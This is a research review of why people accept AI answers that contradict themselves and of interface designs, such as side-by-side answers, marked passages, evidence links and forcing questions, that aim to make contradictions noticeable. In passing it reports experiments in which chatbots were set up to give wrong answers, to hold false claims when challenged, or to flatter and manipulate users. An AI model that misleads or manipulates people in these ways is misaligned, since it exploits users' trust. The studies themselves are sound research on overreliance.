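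## Why do people who notice a contradiction still accept the answer?

Some people notice that Brazil's population figures contradict the answer "yes" and submit "yes" anyway. Nobody knows how common this is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle AI errors and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly.

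The best figures come from an experiment on a slightly different kind of error. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Each person read three answers of about 200 words, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one case, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the answer gave a two-week delivery time. Participants marked any paragraphs they wanted changed. At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

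| What people said afterwards | Cases | Accepted the flawed paragraph | Named the error in a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed this error | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% | 4% |

People who noticed the error usually rejected the paragraph. When people accepted a flawed paragraph, they had noticed the error only about 18% of the time. A vague suspicion made almost no difference, so it doesn't count as "noticing" here.

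The 24% figure is uncertain because people were told what the error was before they were asked whether they had noticed it. Some may have claimed to notice an error they had missed, which would make the figure too high. Others may have been reluctant to admit accepting an error they had seen, which would make it too low. The errors also weren't contradictions within the answer. Participants knew the one-week deadline was right, but a reader of a self-contradictory answer may not know which half to believe, so acceptance could be higher.

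If the 24% figure applies to the contradictory answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the earlier formula implies that only 23% of readers noticed the contradiction.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), in which people questioned GPT-3.5 about its answers, offers some evidence that noticing a contradiction matters. In 40 cases, people reached the right answer by getting the model to contradict itself, by piecing together its responses, or both. The contradictions generally left them with low confidence in the model's answer. But because all 40 cases ended with the right answer, they can't show how many other people noticed a contradiction and kept the wrong answer.

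### When the answer matches what people already think

Someone who already believes that most South Americans live in Brazil has a reason to trust the "yes" more than the figures. Many of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment probably appealed to people because they matched what those people already believed.

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that a good fit also matters after people notice an error. The assistant first asked half of the participants about two of the three parts of each decision, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then followed their choices. These participants accepted 72% of the flawed paragraphs on the parts they had been asked about and 59% of those on the third part.

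By a rough estimate from the published percentages, people who said they had noticed the error named it in a request in about 21 of 33 cases when the paragraph followed their own choice, and in about 33 of 39 cases when it didn't. This assumes that everyone who named an error also said they had noticed it, which was nearly always true. The numbers are small, and a preference for installing a lock is different from a belief about Brazil. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that answering a question may have made that part of the decision feel settled.

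If people accept a contradictory answer mainly because it matches what they already believe, those who start out believing "no" should almost never accept a contradictory "yes". Kim and colleagues couldn't test this because they measured unaided answers only in a separate pilot group. A better experiment would ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

### Treating the conflict as a slip

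People often correct each other's slips without comment. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because people assume others are trying to be relevant and clear. A reader who assumes this of a chatbot may decide that one of two conflicting figures is a typing error and that the answer is still right.

In the Brazil example, a charitable reader has to change only one digit to make the "yes" correct. If the population were 313 million instead of 213 million, Brazil would have 73% of the continent's people.

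*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots for their own work. Six pointed out inaccuracies but accepted them without checking further. One noticed that a summary named the model as GPT-4 when the summarized paper had used GPT-4V, but said "it kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing".

Others first suspected that they had caused the problem themselves. One participant wanted papers on storytelling, but the chatbot's second answer didn't focus on them. The participant reread their first prompt and briefly blamed the word "narratives" in it. In fact, the chatbot's first answer had opened by mentioning storytelling but hadn't suggested any papers about it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, users also explained away things that struck them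 as odd, with excuses such as "that's probably just how the LLM works."

Readers probably stop excusing a contradiction when it affects something they need. The participant who let GPT-4 pass checked what the summary meant by "prior research", because the purpose of the task was to understand the data. The purpose of the Brazil question is to get a yes or no, so charity should be a weaker explanation there. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people to correct the answer. People who treated the contradiction as a slip should be able to say which word or number was wrong.

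### Not knowing which half is wrong

A reader who can't tell which statement is false still has to submit something, and the main answer is the only part they can submit as written. Kim and colleagues' results partly fit this idea. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation, but the difference was only about 3.5 percentage points. Most people still gave the main answer, perhaps after disregarding the explanation.

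But the details in those answers clearly pointed to the other option. Readers therefore seem most likely to have kept the "yes" by default if they noticed something was wrong but didn't work out what it meant. They would resemble the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who suspected a problem but still accepted 90% of the flawed paragraphs.

When the conflicting claims come from different people, a reader can also ask who said what. In 2012, Braasch and colleagues proposed the discrepancy-induced source comprehension hypothesis, which predicts that a conflict will make readers pay more attention to sources. Readers can fit two conflicting claims into a single picture of events by remembering who made each one. They tested the hypothesis with short news stories in which two sources either agreed or disagreed. When the sources disagreed, readers looked longer at the words naming them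 and remembered more of the sources.

An AI answer often merges its sources into a single account, which may remove this option. If the Google overview about the film *Good Grief* had given both sources' dates without saying where each came from, a reader would have had no reason to prefer either. This is a conjecture, since the experiments with AI answers described here don't test it. An experiment could test it by showing everyone the same contradictory answer but naming the source of each claim for only half of them.

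Naming the sources wouldn't always lead people to the right choice. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, one researcher was using a chatbot connected to Consensus, an academic search engine. The chatbot called a paper a "study", but Consensus labelled it a systematic review. The researcher distrusted the chatbot and discarded the paper because of the label, which was wrong.

### When checking seems to cost too much

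People may also accept a doubtful answer because finding the right one isn't worth the effort. Suppose a reader earns 20 cents for a right answer and thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is wrong. Checking is worth at most 6 cents on average. If it takes two minutes, it pays at most $1.80 an hour.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose study Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, ran five experiments in which people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the AI's explanations were to check, and how much money people could earn, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong advice. People overrelied on the AI less when they were paid more, or when it gave explanations that were much easier to check than the maze was to solve alone. Whether people accept an AI's advice seems to depend at least partly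 on whether they think checking it is worthwhile, not only on how much they trust the AI.

Similarly, the researchers observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues skipped checks when an answer agreed with what they knew or when an error wouldn't affect their work.

A contradiction changes this calculation because the reader has already found the problem and only has to work out which statement is true. That takes almost no effort for the Brazil answer but more for the two dates given for Tesla's first car.

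Zheng and colleagues' experiment counts against the effort of checking as the full explanation. Anyone who suspected a problem could have compared the paragraph with a short list of requirements beside the chat, but most accepted it anyway. However, accepting the answer took one click, while asking for a change meant writing a request, so effort may have discouraged people from complaining more than from checking. Kim and colleagues' participants didn't face this obstacle, because they could reject an answer by choosing the other option.

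### Deferring to the AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Its three preregistered experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, as in the bat-and-ball problem.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

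People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot didn't follow its answer.

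| Experiment and condition | Didn't follow a right answer | Didn't follow a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.3% | 20.2% |
| Second, no time limit | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 27.7% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% |

These figures show how readily people adopt wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence of why. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people already find tempting, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot might have reached the same answer without it. Someone who thought hard about the chatbot's justification and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

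The best evidence for deference is that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. But Shaw and Nave didn't give people contradictory answers or measure whether they had noticed an error, so the results can't show what people do after noticing one.

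In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot that 77 people used for three tasks. One task was to rank items by how useful they would be for survival, for example on the moon. The researchers identified a group of nine heavily reliant participants who tended to pause and then question the chatbot, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant recalled discussing a disagreement with the chatbot and said "it convinced me".

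These people asked the same chatbot instead of looking elsewhere, which Liu and colleagues describe as noticing a possible problem without acting on it effectively. Deference is one possible cause, but the study's design could also have contributed. The researchers had designed the chatbot to stick to its false claims when challenged, told participants to use it, and set a time limit. The chatbot's claims also conflicted with what participants knew, not with other statements in the same answer.

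Some people defer more openly. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a participant who knew little about AI responded to a chatbot's flattery by saying, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right."

People can rely on an AI more without trusting it more. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 52% of flawed answers unchanged when the assistant had asked questions first and 39% when it hadn't, but their trust ratings didn't detectably differ. Nine of the 16 researchers in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study said they didn't trust chatbots but used them because they were useful. If people accept answers they've noticed are contradictory because they defer to the AI, those who trust AI more should accept the answer more often than others who notice the same contradiction, but this still needs to be tested.

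### Don't people abandon algorithms that make mistakes?

The main objection to all these explanations is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015. In their experiments, some people watched a statistical model forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and saw the real results. They were then less willing to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. If people react this strongly to mistakes, a visible contradiction should make them reject an AI answer.

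The two situations differ in several ways:

| | Forecasting experiments | A contradictory AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn of the error | They see the real result | They have to compare statements |
| What they know afterwards | The forecast was wrong | Something in the answer is wrong |
| What they decide | Whether to use the model for future forecasts | Whether to adopt this answer |
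| What else they can use | Their own or another person's forecast | Often only a guess |

Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that feedback matters. Without it, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers only slightly more often than its right ones. With feedback and a bonus, they rejected twice as many wrong answers but fewer right ones. They seem to have become more selective, since a general aversion to the chatbot would have made them reject more of both. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the bonus.

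Without feedback, people may never learn that they have reason to distrust the AI's answers. In the first experiment, participants who received more wrong answers weren't detectably less confident at the end.

Later research also found that people don't always dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. Dietvorst and colleagues themselves reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always change or ignore part of an answer, so they have less reason to stop using the chatbot altogether.

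Both findings can therefore be true of the same person. Someone who notices a contradiction may trust the chatbot less, as those who flagged errors in Park and colleagues' experiment did, and may use it less in future. They may still submit its answer today because they have nothing better. To test this, researchers would have to track people's later questions as well as the one that got the contradictory answer.

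### How experienced users check answers

The researchers in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study had all used chatbots for research before. Each spent 30 minutes on a task they had already planned, thinking aloud, without knowing that the study was about checking. They often left the chatbot to do it:

- To find out whether a cited paper existed, they searched for it in Google Scholar.
- To judge whether a source was reliable, they looked at the journal or the author's other work.
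- To check a claim, they opened the paper and searched for the chatbot's wording, which failed when it had rephrased the original.
- Some asked a second chatbot, although different models can make the same mistakes.

When answers in a conversation didn't fit together, three participants reread the chat to see whether their own prompt or the chatbot had caused the problem. Others had learned to distrust the start of an answer, because it often repeated the question and made the rest look more relevant than it was. One of them had started ignoring the first paragraph.

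Participants checked selectively. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing, and by then they might have forgotten their doubts. Another, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked one up in the original paper. It was accurate except that it joined two separate sentences, and the participant didn't check the next two quotations. People who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while those new to a subject often didn't check at all.

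These observations probably miss many decisions not to check, because people make such decisions too quickly to mention them aloud. People's own accounts of their habits aren't a reliable substitute. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI, yet participants as a whole accepted about 61% of the flawed paragraphs.

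## Which interfaces make contradictions noticeable, and do they help?

Readers often miss contradictions, so software could look for them. Researchers have tried showing several answers side by side, marking doubtful passages, linking claims to evidence, and making people decide before they see the AI's answer. Some of these designs make conflicts much easier to see. There is less evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the best result comes from an experiment in which the checker made no mistakes.

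### How software finds a contradiction

A typical program splits the answer into claims, labels each pair of claims as consistent or conflicting, and shows the reader the conflicts. The labels often come from a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement supports another, contradicts it, or does neither.

*LegalWiz* (2025), a system for finding contradictions in legal documents, combines an inference model with GPT-4o, which checks whether both statements can be true at once. Each model gives the pair a 1 for a contradiction or a 0 for none, and the system averages these values, weighted by confidence. If the inference model gives a 1 with 60% confidence and GPT-4o gives a 0 with 90% confidence, the pair scores 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. People then check the most likely contradictions.

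The number of pairs of claims grows quickly as an answer gets longer. An answer with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 12 claims make 66. If the software wrongly flags 5% of consistent pairs, a consistent 12-claim answer gets about three false flags on average. If the mistakes are independent, about 97% of such answers get at least one. To reduce that share to 10%, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.16% of pairs.

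Comparing pairs would also miss the contradiction in the Brazil answer, because any two of its three claims can be true together. The software could compare claims in threes, but 12 claims make 220 sets of three, and the same 5% error rate would produce 11 false flags.

A model can also read the whole answer and give a single verdict on whether it contradicts itself. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the best model got this right 77% of the time. A single verdict leaves less room for false alarms, but it doesn't show the reader where the contradiction is.

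False alarms remain a problem because contradictions are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 answers contradict themselves, and the software catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the other 990. The reader then sees about 50 false warnings and nine real ones.

Models differ greatly in how many contradictions they catch. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 contradictory descriptions of where fictional places lie. Such a description can be impossible even if no two of its statements conflict, as when A is north of B, B is north of C, and C is north of A.

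| Model | Contradictions recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| o4-mini | 99% |

The last three are reasoning models, and newer ones may do better still. But every description in this test was contradictory, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

False flags were a serious problem for older models. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a test of whether software could mark the unsupported parts of an answer, only 18.4% of what GPT-4-turbo marked was unsupported. More recently, only about 54% of the contradiction flags that Wang and colleagues checked were correct.

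### Comparing several answers to the same question

Software can also ask a model the same question many times and look for disagreement among the answers. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that does this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The interface collects about 20 answers, displays one, and checks it against the others.

The software splits the displayed answer into claims such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish". It turns each claim into a question (what is his nationality?), looks for a reply in each of the other answers, and groups replies that mean the same thing. Small coloured bars above the key words show how many of the other answers support the claim, contradict it or leave it out.

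This method compares answers with each other, so it can miss a contradiction within a single answer. If a model gave the Brazil answer every time, with the same "yes" and the same two population figures, every claim would appear to have full support. The method would also miss any other false claim that the model repeated in every answer.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

A warning that makes people reject more wrong answers may have helped them spot errors or may have made them suspicious of everything. Researchers need to compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones to find out which. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have only become more suspicious. A helpful design widens the gap between the rates, as showing arguments for and against an answer seemed to do in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

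*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. It compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often people followed the advice in two of them.

| Presentation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| C4 | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

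People made the right decision 61.8% of the time with C1 and 66.9% with C4. They did better with C4 mainly because they followed more of the advice, both right and wrong, and most of it was right. They were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. If half the advice had been wrong and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, they would have made the right decision 55.8% of the time with C1 and 56.4% with C4.

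### Several answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to answers that disagree. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had sometimes correctly answered the United Kingdom and sometimes answered Germany. The researchers edited one answer of each kind to at most 180 words, with matching supporting details, and paraphrased each twice.

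Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from "Infomigo", a fictional AI assistant. The researchers used every combination and order of right and wrong passages, 14 in all, with 18 people for each. Participants then answered three questions without looking anything up. One was about the main answer, one about a supporting detail whose wording differed between passages, and one about a detail that was the same in all of them. Participants also rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

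People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity lower than people whose passages agreed. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.18 standard deviations with two passages and 0.13 with three. One participant concluded that "You can't trust it to give you a real answer", but another thought "the reasoning behind it seemed sound".

Lee and colleagues also report that conflicting passages improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and an improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how many passages were right and which came first. The improvement was 0.13 standard deviations overall and 0.11 with two passages, with no significant effect for three. People did better on the main answer and the reworded detail, but not on the detail that was the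 same in every passage.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the conflict made people read more carefully. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". But passages conflict whenever some are right and some are wrong, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of a conflict from that of the number of right passages. Someone who reads one right passage and one wrong one is more likely to answer correctly than someone who reads two wrong ones, even if the conflict doesn't lead to more careful reading.

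The researchers then used their data to simulate AIs that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Reading two passages improved comprehension compared with reading one, and the benefit grew as the AI became more accurate. Conflict seems unlikely to cause this benefit, because it becomes rarer as accuracy rises. If each passage is right or wrong independently, half of all pairs conflict at 50% accuracy, but only about 4% do at 98%. Perhaps reading the same information twice helped. Three passages lowered comprehension at nearly every level of accuracy, which Lee and colleagues attributed to the extra reading and to people going with the majority.

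The best evidence on whether people became better judges comes from those whose first answer differed from the AI's. The table shows how many of them switched to the answer that all or most of the passages gave.

| Passages | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

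When one passage disagreed with the other two, people were less willing to give up their own answer, about equally so whether the majority was right or wrong. They seem to have become more suspicious but no better at judging which answer was right. The numbers are small, though, and they leave out people who saw one passage for each country, since those people had no majority to follow.

The order of the passages also mattered. People did worse on the main answer when the first passage was wrong. This suggests that the first of several conflicting answers has an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of two contradictory sentences in one answer.

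### Marking doubtful passages

Marks in the text can direct readers to a problem without giving them a second answer to read. Cheng and colleagues asked ten people to use RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone. Nine of them thought the coloured bars and the lists of alternatives were the most useful.

Participants often dealt with a conflict by making the text vaguer. The displayed answer said Featherstone was born in Leominster, Massachusetts, but other answers named different cities in the state, so two people shortened it to "Massachusetts". Another changed the year 2007 to "2000s". These edits let participants avoid a possible error without working out which version was right.

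Participants disagreed about what to do when most of the other answers left a claim out. One deleted such claims, while another kept minor details as long as nothing contradicted them. A third accepted a detail because it made sense, even though no other answer supported it. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the edited biographies were more accurate, so their study can't show whether the marks improved people's judgment.

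The evidence for another early system, *HILL* (2024), is similarly limited. Participants in a 17-person survey thought it drew attention to possible errors better than ChatGPT's usual interface did, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may have been trying to please them. HILL flagged between 60% and 67% of its own wrong answers.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to marking contradictions within a single answer. The software highlights doubtful words and sentences, and passages whose parts seem to be in tension. It ranks these by how much they need checking, explains the possible problem and suggests what to do next.

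Statements that seem to contradict each other can both be true. In interviews before the researchers built U-Lens, one participant wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. These dates match the supernova that created the Crab Nebula and the discovery of the pulsar inside it, so both statements may have been true. Marking the apparent conflict would still be useful if it led the reader to find out why the dates differ.

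In the main test, 18 regular chatbot users each checked two long answers written by the small open model Qwen3-8B. They used U-Lens for one. For the other, they saw a label on each sentence rating its estimated support as low, medium or high. They could make up to five checks on each answer, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

| Result | U-Lens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
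| Checks spent on text with no error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |

U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but the difference in correct judgments wasn't statistically significant. The results cover every kind of doubtful text, so they don't show how well U-Lens works for contradictions alone. They also don't show how people would have done with a plain answer, because everyone had some kind of help.

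### Linking claims to evidence

A link can show readers the evidence behind a claim, so they don't have to find it themselves. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested links in AI answers about visitors to an online shop. A panel beside each claim showed the calculation behind it, including which visitors the AI had counted and how many of them had reached the checkout.

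In one experiment, 90 people who worked with data rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. For example, one was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844 times. A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw the panels. When a claim was wrong, the panel group saw both the claim and the conflicting evidence marked in red.

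| Shown with the claim | Rating of right claims | Rating of wrong claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Panel with red marks | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones as slightly more accurate than the right ones. People who also saw the panels rated the right ones as much more accurate. But the red marks were always correct, so people could do very well just by believing them. The experiment can't show what would happen if the checker missed some errors or marked some claims wrongly.

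The code had no red marks, but people who saw it rated correct claims higher and wrong claims lower than people who saw only the claims. Evidence can apparently help even when nobody points out the error, at least for people who work with data and are judging one claim at a time.

In an earlier experiment with 90 other people, all ten claims were right. The average rating was 0.93 for claims alone, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with panels. So the panels increased belief in right claims even when there were no red marks for contrast. Neither experiment showed wrong claims with panels that had no red marks, which might have increased belief in those claims too.

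Both experiments measured ratings, and Law and colleagues note that someone who rates a claim as wrong may not know how to correct it. They also cite Kim and colleagues' experiment as evidence that highlighting inconsistencies can reduce overreliance. But that experiment had no highlighting, so participants had to notice the contradictions on their own.

A panel like this could help readers of the Brazil answer by showing 213 ÷ 430 = 49.5% beside the words "more than two thirds", since most of them probably skip that calculation. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if people looked at the panel. Law and colleagues' participants always had the panel in front of them, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source.

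### Making people decide first

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people so that they think before accepting an AI's output, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they did better with it. The functions also mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard.

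de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried a gentler approach, giving people only part of the AI's explanation so that they had to work out the rest. In two experiments with a total of 474 people, who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The effect depended on how hard the task was and on people's need for cognition.

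Reducing overreliance helps only if people don't also start rejecting right answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

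According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who got them accepted flawed work least often, but their rate was significantly lower only than that of people who got the "what if" questions, not that of the control group. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected good work. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although people who got them accepted flawed work most often.

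A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. People who answered questions about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the unadjusted data but the least accurate in the adjusted analysis, where their odds of being right were less than half the control group's. The paper nevertheless describes the two results as consistent. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were harder. A simple coding mistake, in which the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, would explain both reversals. If so, the questions did help, but readers can't confirm this from the paper alone.

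Forcing people to decide first can also backfire. In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do gave 151 Vietnamese students a multiple-choice question about a reading passage and an AI response supporting a particular wrong option. Some students saw the response immediately, in either confident or hesitant wording. Others answered first, with or without guidance on how to approach the text, then saw the confident version and answered again.

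| Condition | Students | Right at first | Right at the end | Chose the AI's wrong option at first | Chose it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident response at once | 49 | not asked | 45% | not asked | 35% |
| Hesitant response at once | 30 | not asked | 30% | not asked | 40% |
| Answered first | 42 | 36% | 21% | 40% | 64% |
| Answered first, with guidance | 30 | 47% | 20% | 23% | 53% |

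Among students who answered first, the number with the right answer fell from 29 to 15 after they saw the AI's response, so at least 14 dropped a right answer. The students' confidence didn't change significantly. Nguyen and Do suggest that the students felt uneasy when the AI's answer differed from theirs and resolved this by deferring to it.

The experiment used only one question, which is a weak basis for a general conclusion. The students who saw the confident response immediately did about as well (45% right) as the others had done before seeing any AI response (40%), so many of them may have ignored it. The AI was always wrong, so the experiment shows that committing to an answer didn't protect students from bad advice, but not how they would have responded to good advice.

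Another approach is to leave out the main answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment that included advice with an "implicit answer", which people had to work out themselves. For the Brazil question, the chatbot would give the two populations and leave the reader to do the division. Without a "yes", there would be no contradiction, and reading the figures would be the only way to get an answer from the chatbot. But this would take more effort, and some people would get the calculation wrong.

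### Ignored warnings and unmarked text

Warnings can fail by flagging too much or too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automated aids showing that people often stop using an aid that gives false alarms, and that they miss problems an aid doesn't flag.

Experiments can understate the problem of false alarms in daily use, because errors are so common in the test material. In *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), GPT-5 labelled the sentences of 100 answers as supported by a document, contradicted by it or impossible to verify. The researchers had planted at least one error in 63 of the answers. A warning about these answers is much more likely to be right than one about a chatbot that seldom contradicts itself, so people may learn to ignore warnings in daily use even if they found them helpful in an experiment.

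As people rely more on the marks, they may read the unmarked text less closely. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Several U-Lens users described reading it less closely. One said they "did not read the unmarked content very carefully", and another said they would never check an unmarked sentence. But 13 of the 18 users also said the marks had made them question details they would otherwise have accepted.

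Whether a tool helps overall therefore depends on how many contradictions it catches. Suppose readers catch 40% of contradictions without help. With the tool, they catch 90% of the marked contradictions but only 10% of the unmarked ones, because they skim the rest. If the tool marks 60% of contradictions, readers catch more than before:

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 10% = 58%

If it marks only 30%, they catch fewer than they would have caught without it:

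0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 10% = 34%

With these invented numbers, the tool has to mark at least 37.5% of contradictions to do more good than harm. A reader who knew that the tool missed most of them might keep reading carefully, but would then save little effort.

Most designs also take time. U-Lens was faster to use than labels on every sentence, but eight of its 18 users complained of too much or repetitive information, and one spent extra time looking for problems the tool hadn't marked. Side-by-side answers give people two or three times as much to read. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend showing a single answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time.

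### What current products show

Of the systems described here, only U-Lens looks for tensions within a single answer and shows them to users. Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues compared different answers, Law and colleagues compared claims with data, and the forcing experiments tested whether people would follow flawed AI output. There is still no direct evidence that marking a contradiction within an answer helps people tell whether the main answer is right.

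Current chatbots don't seem to offer such marks as a standard feature. The nearest example is probably the "Double-check response" option in Google's Gemini web app. Law and colleagues say it highlights doubtful claims in red and accurate ones in green, and shows sources when users click. It checks claims against the web, so it might catch a false "yes" about Brazil, but it isn't designed to compare the "yes" with the population figures below it. Users also have to ask for the check, and someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong has little reason to ask.

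The green highlighting may also mislead readers. In the Brazil answer, both population figures could be green because they are roughly right. If the software failed to mark the "yes" in red, the answer would look largely verified, even though the figures contradict the "yes".

Developers could instead have the software remove contradictions before anyone sees them. Cheng and colleagues mention a system, ChatProtect, that does this by resolving contradictions between several answers from the same model. For the Brazil question, changing the "yes" to "no" would give the reader the right answer. But if the software changed the population figures to fit the "yes", the answer would be consistent but still wrong, and the reader would lose the only clue in the text to the mistake.
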